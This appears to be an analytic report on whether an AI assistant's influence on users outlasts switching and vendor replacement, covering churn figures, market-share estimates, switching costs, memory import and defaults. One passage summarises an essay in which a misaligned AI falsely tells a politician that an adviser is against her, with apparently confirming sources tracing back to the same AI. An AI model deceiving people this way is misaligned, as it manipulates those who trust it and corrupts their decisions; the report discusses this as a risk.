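# Whether the influence of AI assistants survives users switching and vendors being replaced

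## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that lets people talk to a language model or give it tasks. Hundreds of millions of people use one, for anything from tidying up an email to thinking through a vote or a diagnosis, and its responses can change what they believe, write and decide. People disagree about how long that influence can last. One view is that no assistant keeps its influence for long, because users can easily switch to a rival and new rivals keep arriving. The opposing view is that switching changes very little, because the rival has much the same influence.

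Suppose a woman used assistant A every day for a year, then closed her account and moved to assistant B. During that year she asked A about a medical test result, had it redraft most of her work emails, and discussed a local referendum with it. This report asks what remains of A's influence on her after the switch.

She may still hold the view of the referendum that she formed while reading A's summary, and some of A's phrasing may have settled into her own writing. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models affect people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning, and they add that AI-written text can also affect people who merely deal with it. A may therefore have slightly influenced her colleagues too, though they never used it. She has also got used to asking an assistant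 before she asks anyone else, and she keeps that habit with B. A might also have influenced B, if B's makers trained it on text that A produced. Or B may give the same answers as A, in which case switching has changed little for her.

### Four things that might survive

"A's influence" can mean the influence of a company, a product, a series of models, or AI assistants in general, and these influences can end at different times.

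The company, or vendor, is whoever offers the assistant, whether or not it trained the underlying model. The product is the assistant, including its name, app and stored conversations. A product can continue through many changes of model. In *What to expect when models change*, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it regularly retires older models, and that their past conversations and the background they have shared can carry over to newer ones.

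A lineage is a series of models in which each draws on earlier ones. A model may draw on their weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), their training data, their outputs, or a company's documents on how its models should behave. Most lineages stay inside one company, but a lineage can span several. The AI layer is all AI assistants and AI-written answers, whoever supplies them.

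An invented case shows how a company, its product, its model lineage and the AI layer can keep or lose users separately. A company sells an assistant that runs on its own models. Training becomes too expensive, so the company puts another firm's model behind the same name and app. The company and the product keep every user, but the lineage loses them all. Meanwhile, a third firm has copied the old models' way of answering into its own model, so the lineage gains users under a name that nobody connects with it. A year later, the company goes bankrupt and its customers move to four rivals. The company and product now have no users, the lineage still has the third firm's customers, and the AI layer has kept all the original users.

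Most of those people might never notice the change of model. The technology analyst Evans argues in *How will OpenAI compete?* that users of an app built on a cloud-hosted language model neither know nor care which model it uses.

### What influence consists of

An influence channel is a regular way an assistant affects people's beliefs, language or choices, such as through a summary someone reads before voting or a draft she sends after changing two words. Its influence depends on four things. Reach is how many people use the assistant and what share of their assistant use it gets. Effect per use is how much one exchange shifts a belief, a habit of wording or a decision. Direction is which way it shifts them. Duration is how long the change lasts after the exchange.

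This distinction matters for the woman who moved to B. Her move ended A's reach over her immediately, but it didn't change the opinions she had already formed with A, which fade or persist at their own rate.

Suppose that assistant A's answers on a referendum move its users 3 points towards "yes" on a 100-point scale, and that assistant B's answers move its users 1 point towards "yes". The average, 2 points towards "yes", is the shared component, the part of the assistants' influence that points the same way at every vendor. The vendor-specific component is each assistant's difference from that average, +1 for A and −1 for B. When a user switches from A to B, the push on her falls from 3 points to 1, because the shared component stays at 2 while the vendor-specific component changes from +1 to −1. If B had moved its users 3 points towards "no", the shared component would have been zero and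 switching would have reversed the push.

The same sum works for any number of assistants. Write each assistant's effect per use as s + d, where s is the average over all assistants and d is that assistant's own deviation from it. The push on the whole population is then

s × (total use) + the sum, over all assistants, of (its use × its d).

The first term depends only on total use. Switching moves use from one assistant to another, so it can change only the second term. Much of the dispute is about which term is larger.

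### Terms for movement between assistants

Churn is the share of an assistant's users who stop using it in a given period. If monthly churn is c and every user is equally likely to leave, the fraction of today's users who remain after n months is (1 − c)^n. At 5% monthly churn, 54% remain after one year and 16% after three. New users can hide this loss, since an assistant's total number of users can grow every month even when most of the people who used it three years ago have left.

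A switching cost is whatever a user loses or must redo when moving to another assistant. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe how such costs bind customers to a vendor when products are incompatible, making it harder to change supplier even when a more efficient one appears. For assistants, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation history, the personalization based on it, and links to other software as sources of switching costs. Someone who has confided in an assistant for years also loses its tailored memory and has to teach a new one her preferences from scratch, a cost that *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) treats as partly psychological.

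Multi-homing means using more than one assistant in the same period. It seems to be common. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which fewer than one in five active users used only one platform. Multi-homing makes churn an incomplete measure. If our user had kept A for her emails and taken everything else to B, A would have lost most of its reach over her without losing her as a user.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Journalists often call this an "open model" or "open source". Once people have copies, the maker cannot take the model back, and they can keep using it after the maker shuts down.

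Distillation means training one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another. A developer sends many prompts to the older model, the "teacher", collects its answers, and trains the new model, the "student", to reproduce them. If the developer can also see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, each example contains more information. Distillation is one way a lineage can pass from one company to another, with or without the first company's consent.

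### The churn argument

According to the churn argument, no lineage (a series of models) can keep its reach long enough to have a lasting influence on people. The strongest form of the argument requires six premises.

1. Leaving is cheap. Evans describes ChatGPT's use as very wide but thin, and thinks chatbots are hard to tell apart because each amounts to a box for input and a box for output. Where a move does involve work, software can increasingly do it. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI agents can carry out an entire migration, so that lasting lock-in remains only where a vendor holds context that the user cannot export, or where the other parties involved refuse to move.

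2. Rivals can catch up with any leader. Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent models and sees no network effect among them, meaning no mechanism that makes a product more valuable to each user as others join. Windows and Instagram had one, and it protected them from competitors with plenty of money.

3. Open-weight models keep an exit open even if the large vendors stop competing. They trail closed models by only about four months on average, by an Epoch AI estimate cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Price gives businesses a reason to use that exit. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, calls some open models as good as the expensive ones.

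4. Whole platforms get replaced. Netscape led the market for web browsers until Microsoft used its hold on distribution to displace it. Microsoft's victory then mattered less than anyone expected, Evans recalls, because the important products of the consumer internet grew up elsewhere. The chat assistant could go the way of the browser.

5. Successors owe little to what they replace. Either another company built them from other materials, or each round of training overwrites the dispositions of the round before. Turnover is quick even within one vendor: TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the quarterly revenue of Anthropic, the company behind Claude.

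6. Influence needs renewal. Whatever a person took from an assistant fades after she stops using it, or the next assistant's answers displace it.

The market premises, from easy switching to the fall of platforms, imply that a lineage loses its users. The other two premises, about successors and renewal, rule out the remaining ways its influence could last, through later models and through people's memories. Evans's essay is about OpenAI's commercial prospects, not people's beliefs, so it supplies only the market premises. The argument also needs the other two to get from lost customers to lost influence.

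### The layer argument

According to the layer argument, AI assistants as a group have a reach and a shared direction of influence that persist however often users switch vendors.

1. People who leave one assistant go to another, and total use grows. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, describe people turning to these systems to form their positions as well as to express them: to interpret a complicated issue, weigh rival claims and decide what matters.

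2. Assistants from different vendors answer alike. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises research in which separate models gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts, and in which their answers to standard creativity tasks resembled one another more than different people's answers did. The suggested causes are similar architectures, similar training objectives and overlapping methods of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's manner and limits.

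3. Similar answers push people in similar directions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not expect assistants to convert anyone to a single ideology. They have in mind the kind of influence that research on news media has long documented, over which issues get attention and what counts as the problem. When many people rely on a few similarly tuned models, fewer ways of framing an issue stay in circulation.

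4. Nothing outside the conversation reliably corrects the common push. When a newspaper prints something slanted, its competitors can attack it in public. Conversations with an assistant are private, so a slant that every assistant shares has no obvious critic.

5. Competition leaves the shared part alone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that companies hoping for scientific discoveries have a motive to make their models' outputs more varied. They see little such motive in government communications, legal work, finance, healthcare or everyday conversation, where institutions and users often prefer consistent and cautious wording.

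6. The influence spreads beyond users. Sourati and colleagues describe a loop in which people absorb the patterns of AI-written text and pass them on in their own speech and writing, so that even someone who gives up assistants altogether goes on meeting those patterns.

The layer argument is that, in the sum given earlier, s is well above or well below zero and total use is large and not shrinking. It does not depend on who leads the market.

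Both conclusions can be true, since a lineage can vanish while the layer carries on. But the churn argument shows that an influence has ended only if the replacement assistant differs from the original in the respect that matters, while the layer argument holds only if the two are much the same. Whether they are may well vary by subject, since two assistants could give identical advice about a sprained ankle and opposite advice about a tax.

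### Why the question is asked

Much of the interest in this question comes from people who expect far more capable AI systems, and who think those systems will start with the users, trust and habits that today's assistants have built up. When a vendor replaces the model inside an app, the new model immediately has the old one's users, and often their stored conversations too. Habits and expectations may also carry over beyond a single product. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect the assistants people have already used to shape what they want from later ones.

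*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an early 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, is about trust. ("Misaligned" here means pursuing aims that its makers did not intend.) Its central example is a politician whose AI has often given her correct and useful advice about budgets and infrastructure. The AI then tells her, falsely, that a longtime adviser is working against her. She has no particular reason to doubt this more than its earlier claims that were surprising but true, and several of the sources that seem to confirm it trace back to the same AI. The essay also considers what happens if a competing AI exposes the lie. She might become warier of all AIs, ignore the episode, or transfer her trust to the competitor, which would end the first AI's influence but leave her as reliant on AI advice as before.

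A commenter objected that such systems would be in roughly the same position as today's human technical advisers, who are often biased and have real influence but are not extremely persuasive. The essay's author replied that human advisers struggle to reach many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advise have so far done nearly all of the important thinking themselves. The author expects strong AI systems to change both.

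## How far users have moved between assistants

The churn argument depends on people leaving one assistant for another, and over the past year they have appeared to do so. Infobae reports estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic company, that ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to the main assistants' sites fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026. Over the same period, the share for Google's Gemini rose from 13.6% to 25.0% and for Anthropic's Claude from 2.3% to 9.6%.

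Other measures also show ChatGPT's share falling. Sensor Tower, which estimates each assistant's monthly users on phones and the web, put ChatGPT's share of the market at 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% a year later and 46.4% in May 2026, according to Shivam's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*. Apptopia estimates daily users of each assistant's mobile app. ChatGPT's share of those users in the United States fell from 41.8% in January 2026 to 30.7% in September, while Claude's rose from 1.4% to 14.9%, according to the newsletter Big Technology. Comscore tracks the prompts of a large panel of volunteers. ChatGPT's share of those prompts dropped from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, according to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026).

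### Falling share, steady audience

An assistant can lose share without losing users. ChatGPT's website lost share even as its visits rose from about 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September.

A full year of Similarweb's figures, published in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), allows a rough breakdown of the fall in ChatGPT's share. (Momentic is a marketing agency, and its shares for ChatGPT run about a point higher than Infobae's.) In October 2025 ChatGPT had 6.17 billion of the 8.43 billion visits to seven assistants. A year later it had 6.05 billion of 10.68 billion. Its visits fell by 2%, while visits to the other six doubled, from 2.26 billion to 4.63 billion. If ChatGPT had kept all 6.17 billion visits, its share would still have dropped from 73% to 57%, so the visits it lost explain only about half a point of the fall. Charles River Associates'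 *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) similarly concludes from Sensor Tower's data that rivals' launches appear to have enlarged the market as well as redistributing it.

Similarweb's visit estimates can go into the sum given earlier, s × (total use) plus each assistant's use times its d. As an invented example, suppose a visit to ChatGPT moves people 3 points towards "yes" on a question and a visit to any rival moves them 1 point. Treating the six rivals as one assistant, s is 2 and d is +1 for ChatGPT and −1 for the rest. Between the two Octobers, the shared term grows from 16.9 to 21.4 because total use grew, and the vendor-specific term shrinks from 3.9 to 1.4 because use is more evenly spread. The total push rises by about 10%, even though ChatGPT, the assistant with the strongest effect, lost 16 points of share.

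Sensor Tower's shares can also mislead because an assistant's share can fall without it losing any users. ChatGPT's 46.4% in May 2026 corresponds to 1.11 billion monthly users, which implies a total of about 2.4 billion for the whole market. That total counts people once for each assistant they use, so ChatGPT's share goes down when one of its users starts using Claude as well. ChatGPT's monthly users rose from 1.05 billion to 1.11 billion between December and May.

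ChatGPT seems to have lost daily users on American phones. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from Apptopia, estimates that it had 12% fewer in June than at the start of the year. Similarweb, however, estimates that ChatGPT's monthly app users in the US grew 87% between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a summary by the marketing agency Salience. Both estimates could be right if most of the growth came in 2025, or if more people now open the app once a month while fewer open it every day.

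Some smaller assistants have shrunk much faster. Perplexity's web visits fell 60% in the year to October 2026. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its US daily users between March and July, according to Apptopia's September brief, and Microsoft then merged the app with its business app. So an assistant can lose most of its users within months, which is consistent with the churn argument, but the largest one hasn't.

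ChatGPT has won back some share. Between April and September 2026, its share of web visits rose from 53.7% to 56.4%, while Gemini's fell from 26.7% to 25.0%, according to Xataka. In Momentic's monthly series, ChatGPT reached its low point in May, then gained 483 million monthly visits by October, while Gemini lost 266 million. A forecast made in May by extending the previous year's trend would have been wrong about both assistants.

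### Why the estimates disagree

iXBT's *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that Graphite, another marketing agency, puts ChatGPT's share at 81.4% for July to September 2026, Claude's at 6.8% and Gemini's at 5%. Graphite's data also come from Similarweb, so the gap between 81.4% and 56.4% looks odd at first.

About nine in ten of the ChatGPT sessions that Graphite counted in September took place in the mobile app. Its total was 61.35 billion, compared with 5.9 billion visits to the website alone. Graphite adds mobile app sessions to website visits but leaves out desktop apps for lack of reliable data, as Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* explains.

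Leaving out apps would miss most of the use, but adding app sessions to website visits mixes two units. According to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier edition of the study, a website visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, while an app session is a period of actual use with no such rule. Someone who checks ChatGPT on her phone five times in twenty minutes might add five sessions, but doing the same in a browser would add one visit. The combined count therefore favours any assistant that people use mainly on their phones. Graphite compared Similarweb's web estimates with the actual traffic of several sites and found them close, but it had no data to check the app estimates.

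Graphite's figure for Gemini, five percent of the roughly 76 billion sessions in September, looks too low. That is 3.8 billion sessions, of which 2.6 billion were on Gemini's website. The remaining 1.2 billion were in the app, which had 950 million monthly users in July according to Google, so each user would have averaged little more than one session a month. Much of Gemini's use starts inside Android or other Google products, and Graphite's method probably misses a good deal of it.

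Even by Graphite's method, ChatGPT's share of sessions has fallen. It was 89.4% in the last quarter of 2025, when Graphite counted five assistants, and 81.4% in the later count, which added DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the later share would be about 85%, between four and five points below the earlier one.

The main estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Unit | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Left out |
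|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, September 2026, in Infobae | Website visits, worldwide | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | All apps |
| Graphite, July–September 2026, in iXBT | Website visits plus mobile app sessions, worldwide | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | Desktop apps |
| Sensor Tower, May 2026, in Shivam | Monthly users of app or website, 25 markets | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | How much each person uses it |
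| Apptopia, April 2026 | Daily users of mobile apps, US | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% | Websites, other countries |
| Comscore, June 2026, in Digiday | Prompts from a volunteer panel | 50% | 30% | 11% | People outside the panel |

When other companies' software uses a model through its programming interface, the requests produce neither website visits nor app sessions. A bank that runs its customer service on Claude, for example, adds nothing to Claude's share in the first four rows. Assistants inside other products are also hard to count. People can use Copilot within Windows and Office without visiting a website. Momentic's list omits Meta AI because it has no separate website of the right kind, but Apptopia's September brief ranks Meta AI second among assistant apps on American phones, with 17.7% of daily users.

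An assistant's share also depends on which others are counted, since adding one to the list lowers the share of the rest. That may be why Apptopia reported two different shares for ChatGPT in January 2026, 45.3% in its May brief and 41.8% in the data it later gave Big Technology.

A change of web address can also look like a drop in traffic. Microsoft moved Copilot to another address in September and October 2026. Traffic to the old address fell by 52% in October, but Momentic added the two addresses together and found no change in total traffic.

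Similarweb estimates visits using a panel of users, data from partners and internet providers, automated scans of websites, and direct measurements from sites that share their own figures. Xataka points out that one visit may be a question lasting seconds or a long working session. Clicks from assistants to other websites are an even poorer guide to how much people use each assistant. Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95% du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (2026) reports a finding by the search-marketing company BrightEdge that 95.1% of these clicks in August 2026 came from ChatGPT. That figure depends on how often each assistant offers links and how often people follow them, and it leaves out anyone who accepts an assistant's answer without clicking a link.

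Comscore's prompt counts are the closest measure of reach as defined earlier, which includes how much of a person's AI use goes to each assistant. But people who volunteer for a tracking panel may not be typical, and a request for a synonym counts the same as a question about whether to have an operation.

### How many users leave each month

Market shares alone don't show how many users leave, because new users can replace them. Churn rates do. ChatGPT's churn was 25% in February 2026, the lowest of any app in Apptopia's March brief. Claude's was 36%, down from 55% in August 2025, when it was the highest. These are 30-day rates, according to the brief's January edition, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), so they measure the share of users each app loses in a month.

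Under the earlier formula, (1 − c)^n, 750 of 1,000 ChatGPT users remain after one month, 563 after two, 422 after three, 178 after six and 32 after a year. At Claude's February rate, 262 of 1,000 remain after three months and 5 after a year.

The twelve-month figures are almost certainly too low, because many of the people who drop out in one month must come back in a later one. ChatGPT's app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026. If a quarter of them left for good every month, it would need 250 million new users a month, or three billion a year, to stay the same size.

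The formula also wrongly assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. Blacker found churn of 20% in December 2025 among the tenth of Claude's users who spent the most time in the app, against 46% for all its users. If half of an assistant's users left at 5% a month and the other half at 45%, overall churn in the first month would be 25%, the same as ChatGPT's. After a year, 27% of the original users would remain, rather than the 3% the formula gives, and nearly all of them would be from the half who rarely leave. If the heaviest users are also the most loyal, as Blacker's figures suggest, the people an assistant has the most chance to influence are the ones who stay longest. This weakens the churn argument considerably, because average churn can be high while a large group of users stays.

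Sensor Tower's churn rates for ChatGPT are much lower than Apptopia's. They rose from 12.7% in January 2026 to 14.5% in April, while ChatGPT was introducing advertisements. If those are also monthly rates, compounding the April rate would still leave about 15% of users after a year. The two companies probably define a lost user differently. For example, someone who deletes the app and keeps using the website drops out of a count of app users but not a count of all ChatGPT users.

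### The Pentagon dispute as a test of switching

In late February 2026, a political dispute gave many ChatGPT users a reason to leave that had little to do with how well it worked. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and on Friday 27 February it lost its Pentagon contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, with limits similar to Anthropic's. Calls to delete ChatGPT spread on social media, and on Saturday Claude became the most downloaded app in the US App Store.

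*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which uses Sensor Tower's data, reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% that Saturday from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday. The reaction continued after the weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and that weekly uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked between 9 and 15 March at roughly 200% above average.

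People can evidently leave quickly when they want to, but it is much less clear how many did. A fourfold rise in uninstalls is hard to interpret without the usual daily number, which may be tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but Lee also puts them only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's at the time, so Claude could have doubled its audience by attracting fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users.

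The episode is a flawed natural experiment because Claude was already growing. In its March brief, Apptopia dates the rise to late January and attributes it mainly to product improvements and advertising, and less to support for Anthropic's stand. Lee's figures partly fit that account. Claude ranked 124th in the US App Store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before the dispute came to a head. Anthropic had also advertised Claude as an ad-free chatbot during that month's Super Bowl, just as ChatGPT began showing ads to free users.

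But Apptopia's brief covers only the first days of the surge, and the biggest gains came afterwards. Claude's US downloads rose from nearly 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March. Its worldwide web visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, and its share of US daily app users rose from nearly 4% in February to 13.1% in April. The dispute probably sped up a rise that had already begun, but it may not have been the main cause of the later growth. According to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, Seema Shah of Sensor Tower attributes Claude's growth more to demand from professionals, researchers and developers than to any single event.

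Many people also added Claude to their phones without removing ChatGPT. Between January and March, monthly downloads of Claude rose by 6.75 million, while those of all assistant apps together rose by 6.46 million, so downloads of the other apps fell by only about 300,000. In the month after downloading Claude, ChatGPT users spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. Apptopia concluded in its June brief that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users, since most people who used Claude's app also used ChatGPT's. Among those people, the dispute reduced ChatGPT's reach by perhaps an eighth.

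### Whether the newcomers stayed

Claude's monthly US downloads had dropped to 3.26 million by September, less than half the March peak. Downloads count new users, however, so they can fall even if no existing users leave. Usage figures are mixed. Comscore estimates that desktop conversations with Claude reached nearly 40 million in April and fell to 22.3 million in June. YipitData, which tracks spending through a panel of emailed receipts, found slower growth in Claude's subscribers and higher churn in July and August, along with fewer daily sessions, NDTV Profit reports.

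Other measures held steady or improved. Claude's share of US daily app users rose from 13.1% in April to 14.9% in September. Its web visits stayed close to a billion a month from May to September, then rose 24% in October, after Anthropic released three new models. Sensor Tower found that Claude's US churn fell quickly from March onwards, towards ChatGPT's level.

None of these figures tracks the people who installed Claude during the dispute, so the share who stayed can only be guessed. If they left at February's rate of 36% a month, about a quarter of March's newcomers would still have been using the app in June, and 7% in September. People who install an app because of a news story may leave faster than that at first, while those who stay past the first month or two probably leave more slowly. Claude's total audience doesn't show how many stayed either. It could have held steady because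 most of the newcomers stayed or because later arrivals replaced them. September's downloads were still nearly five times January's, high enough for later arrivals to have replaced many of the newcomers.

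## What keeps a user with one assistant

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) traces switching costs to investments a customer has made in one seller and must repeat with the next. Changing banks means closing one account and opening another. New software takes time to learn, and a frequent flyer who changes airlines gives up progress towards a free trip.

Some switching costs recur with every change and others don't. Farrell and Klemperer point out that someone who has learned two products can switch between them without relearning either, while someone who rents equipment must return it and sign a new contract each time. Assistants seem closer to the first case, since a user can keep a free account with each, and the old one will usually still have her conversations if she comes back.

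### When a move is worth making

Suppose a user thinks a rival assistant is worth g dollars a month more to her than her present one, and moving would cost her σ dollars once, counting her time. If she values each month's benefit at δ times the previous month's, with δ between 0 and 1, the rival's total advantage is g + gδ + gδ² and so on, which adds up to g / (1 − δ). She moves if

g / (1 − δ) > σ.

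Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, use the same condition for people choosing between Google and Bing.

Suppose the move would take an evening that she values at $60, and δ is 0.95. She moves if the rival is worth more than $3 a month extra to her, because 3 / 0.05 = 60. If she expects her present assistant to catch up soon, so that δ is only 0.8, the rival must be worth more than $12 a month extra. The faster vendors catch up with one another, the less time a user has to recover the cost of moving. This is a problem for the churn argument, which relies on vendors catching up quickly.

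People may also fail to act on an advantage they say they value. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) estimates from a survey of American AI users that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers. At a δ of 0.95, an otherwise identical assistant without advertisements would be worth $129 to such a user, more than twice the cost of her evening. Yet ChatGPT's churn rose by less than two percentage points while it introduced advertisements. Its users may prefer it for other reasons, may overstate what they would pay, or may never have compared it with another assistant.

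Switching costs also affect what vendors charge. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer present, two identical firms sell to one customer over two periods. If the service costs $10 to provide each time and switching would cost her $4, the firm she chose first can charge almost $14 in the second period before she leaves. Both firms foresee this and compete for her at the start, which drives the first price down to $6. She pays $20 in total, the same as she would without switching costs. Klemperer thinks real customers usually do worse, because firms concentrate on their existing customers and compete less for their rivals' customers.

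Switching costs do little to protect an established vendor from a rival that recruits new customers, because those customers have no assistant to switch from. This may partly explain why visits to ChatGPT's rivals doubled in a year while visits to ChatGPT barely fell.

### Memory and chat history

In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) argues that an assistant's memory of its user, which grows with use, is the strongest form of lock-in yet. For complex tasks, he prefers the assistant he has the most history with. But he has no measurements of the effect, and suggests that future studies measure how long people take to become as productive with a new assistant as they were with the old one.

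An assistant's memory of a user may keep them using it for some subjects but not others. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because its memory included his love of birds and because teaching another model would take too much effort. But he also consulted other assistants when he needed reliable information.

Customers who use a model through its programming interface pay extra when they move a long history to another vendor. Vendors cache the results of processing a text and charge much less when a customer sends the same text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that had a history in its cache with a Qwen model that did not. For a history of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen charged about 26 times as much as DeepSeek.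 But DeepSeek would have charged more than Qwen to process the same history from scratch. The customer pays the higher price only on the first request, because the new vendor then caches the history too. Users on free or fixed-price plans do not pay this charge.

### What import tools carry

Google and Anthropic both let users import what another assistant remembers about them. The user gets this information by asking the old assistant for it. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user copies a prompt from Gemini, pastes it into the other assistant, then pastes the reply back into Gemini.

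Anthropic's version works the same way. Willison (2026) published Anthropic's prompt on 1 March, the day after Claude reached the top of the US App Store. The prompt is a request for every stored memory, including projects, personal details and instructions about tone, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The import can take up to 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*.

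Gemini can also import whole conversations. A user downloads her history from ChatGPT or Claude as a .zip file of up to 5 GB, uploads it, and can then continue the old chats in Gemini.

Some information is lost when a user moves their memories to a new assistant. The old assistant may leave something off its list, and the user may not notice, since few people remember years of conversations well enough to check. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may fail to absorb imported memories. Claude may also drop personal details unrelated to work, because its memory focuses on work. The woman who asked assistant A about her emails and her medical test might find that B knew how she liked her emails but nothing about the test. Google's list of imports includes preferences, facts, context and chats, but not connections to an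 email account or a calendar, so she would probably have to set those up again.

An import can also carry some of the old assistant's influence to the new one. The list of memories is A's description of her, and B uses it to tailor its answers. Google saves imported chats and uses such data to train its models, so ChatGPT's old answers to her could help shape Gemini.

### Whether the law requires portability

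The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and take it to another company. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes AI vendors as subject to the GDPR and to California's privacy law, the CPRA. Assistants therefore fall under a general duty of portability that was not written specifically for them.

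The GDPR duty probably covers the user's side of her conversations, but may not cover everything an assistant has inferred about her. European regulators' guidance excludes conclusions a company draws from a person's data, and these may be the most useful part of an assistant's memory. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires more, including continuous access to the data, but only from services the European Commission has designated. Brcic wants a law that would make an assistant's whole memory portable.

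The GDPR does not oblige a new vendor to accept a user's data. In April 2026 Google's import tool was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, although people there have a legal right to take their data out.

### Habits, subscriptions and connected services

A person's first assistant may set her idea of what an assistant should be like. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, people who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who had used another assistant first. Familiarity could explain the gap, or people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it before the survey. Farrell and Klemperer mention a third possibility from social psychology, that people come to prefer a product because they have chosen it.

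A subscription is a weaker tie, and most users don't have one. Zou found that 32% of ChatGPT's users, 34% of Claude's and 18% of Gemini's were on a paid plan, including plans that an employer or school paid for. Someone who pays monthly loses at most the rest of the month by leaving. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would take a cheaper one, 20% would go to a competitor and 15% would give up AI tools. These are predictions by a small group of enthusiasts, but they suggest that a customer can stop paying without moving to a rival.

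Connections to other services favour companies that sell several products. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "shopping costs" for the trouble of buying related things from different suppliers. Someone whose email, documents and calendar are all with Google might use Gemini to avoid that trouble, just as she buys bread at the supermarket where she buys everything else. A vendor that offers only an assistant has to overcome that convenience as well as match the quality of Gemini's answers.

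### Defaults

Many people keep whatever comes set up on their device. The best evidence on why comes from a field experiment on search engines. Allcott and colleagues recruited American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and recorded their searches for two months. They then randomly assigned the Google users to groups that were given different reasons to try Bing.

One group had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help changing it. That removed most of the effort of switching, but only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing.

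The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and sent no reminder to change back. Of the 81% who accepted, two thirds were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. Among those who kept it and answered a later survey, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered.

The researchers offered a larger group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again. Of those who had switched, 33% kept Bing. Many had found it better than they expected.

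The researchers estimate that switching takes negligible effort, but that 34% of users persistently pay no attention to their choice of search engine. Others stay with Google because they prefer it or because they underrate a rival they have never used. In the model, asking Chrome users to choose a search engine when they install the browser raises Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, while making Bing the default on every browser raises it by 39 points.

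Assistants may differ from search engines here, because most people who use one have already tried another, so fewer of them can be underrating a rival because they haven't tried it. Preinstalling an assistant also doesn't guarantee that people will rely on it. Copilot comes with Windows, and 35% of respondents in Zou's survey had used it in the past month, but only 4% used it as their main assistant. ChatGPT, which people usually have to download or visit, was the main assistant for about two thirds of those who had used it.

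Gemini looks more like Google's search engine. People who mainly used it rated switching costs 2.9 out of 5 as a reason for their choice, the lowest score of any group. Yet they were the least likely to use other assistants for some of their tasks. They seem to stay without feeling that anything prevents them from leaving, so making it easier to leave might not change much.

### Workplace contracts

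At work, the employer often chooses the assistant. Zou found that employers and schools provided 72% of Copilot's paid plans, compared with 33% of Claude's and 21% of ChatGPT's. An employee who dislikes Copilot may have to use it at work but not for personal tasks, where its share was roughly half as large. She also can't use Google's import tool with a work account.

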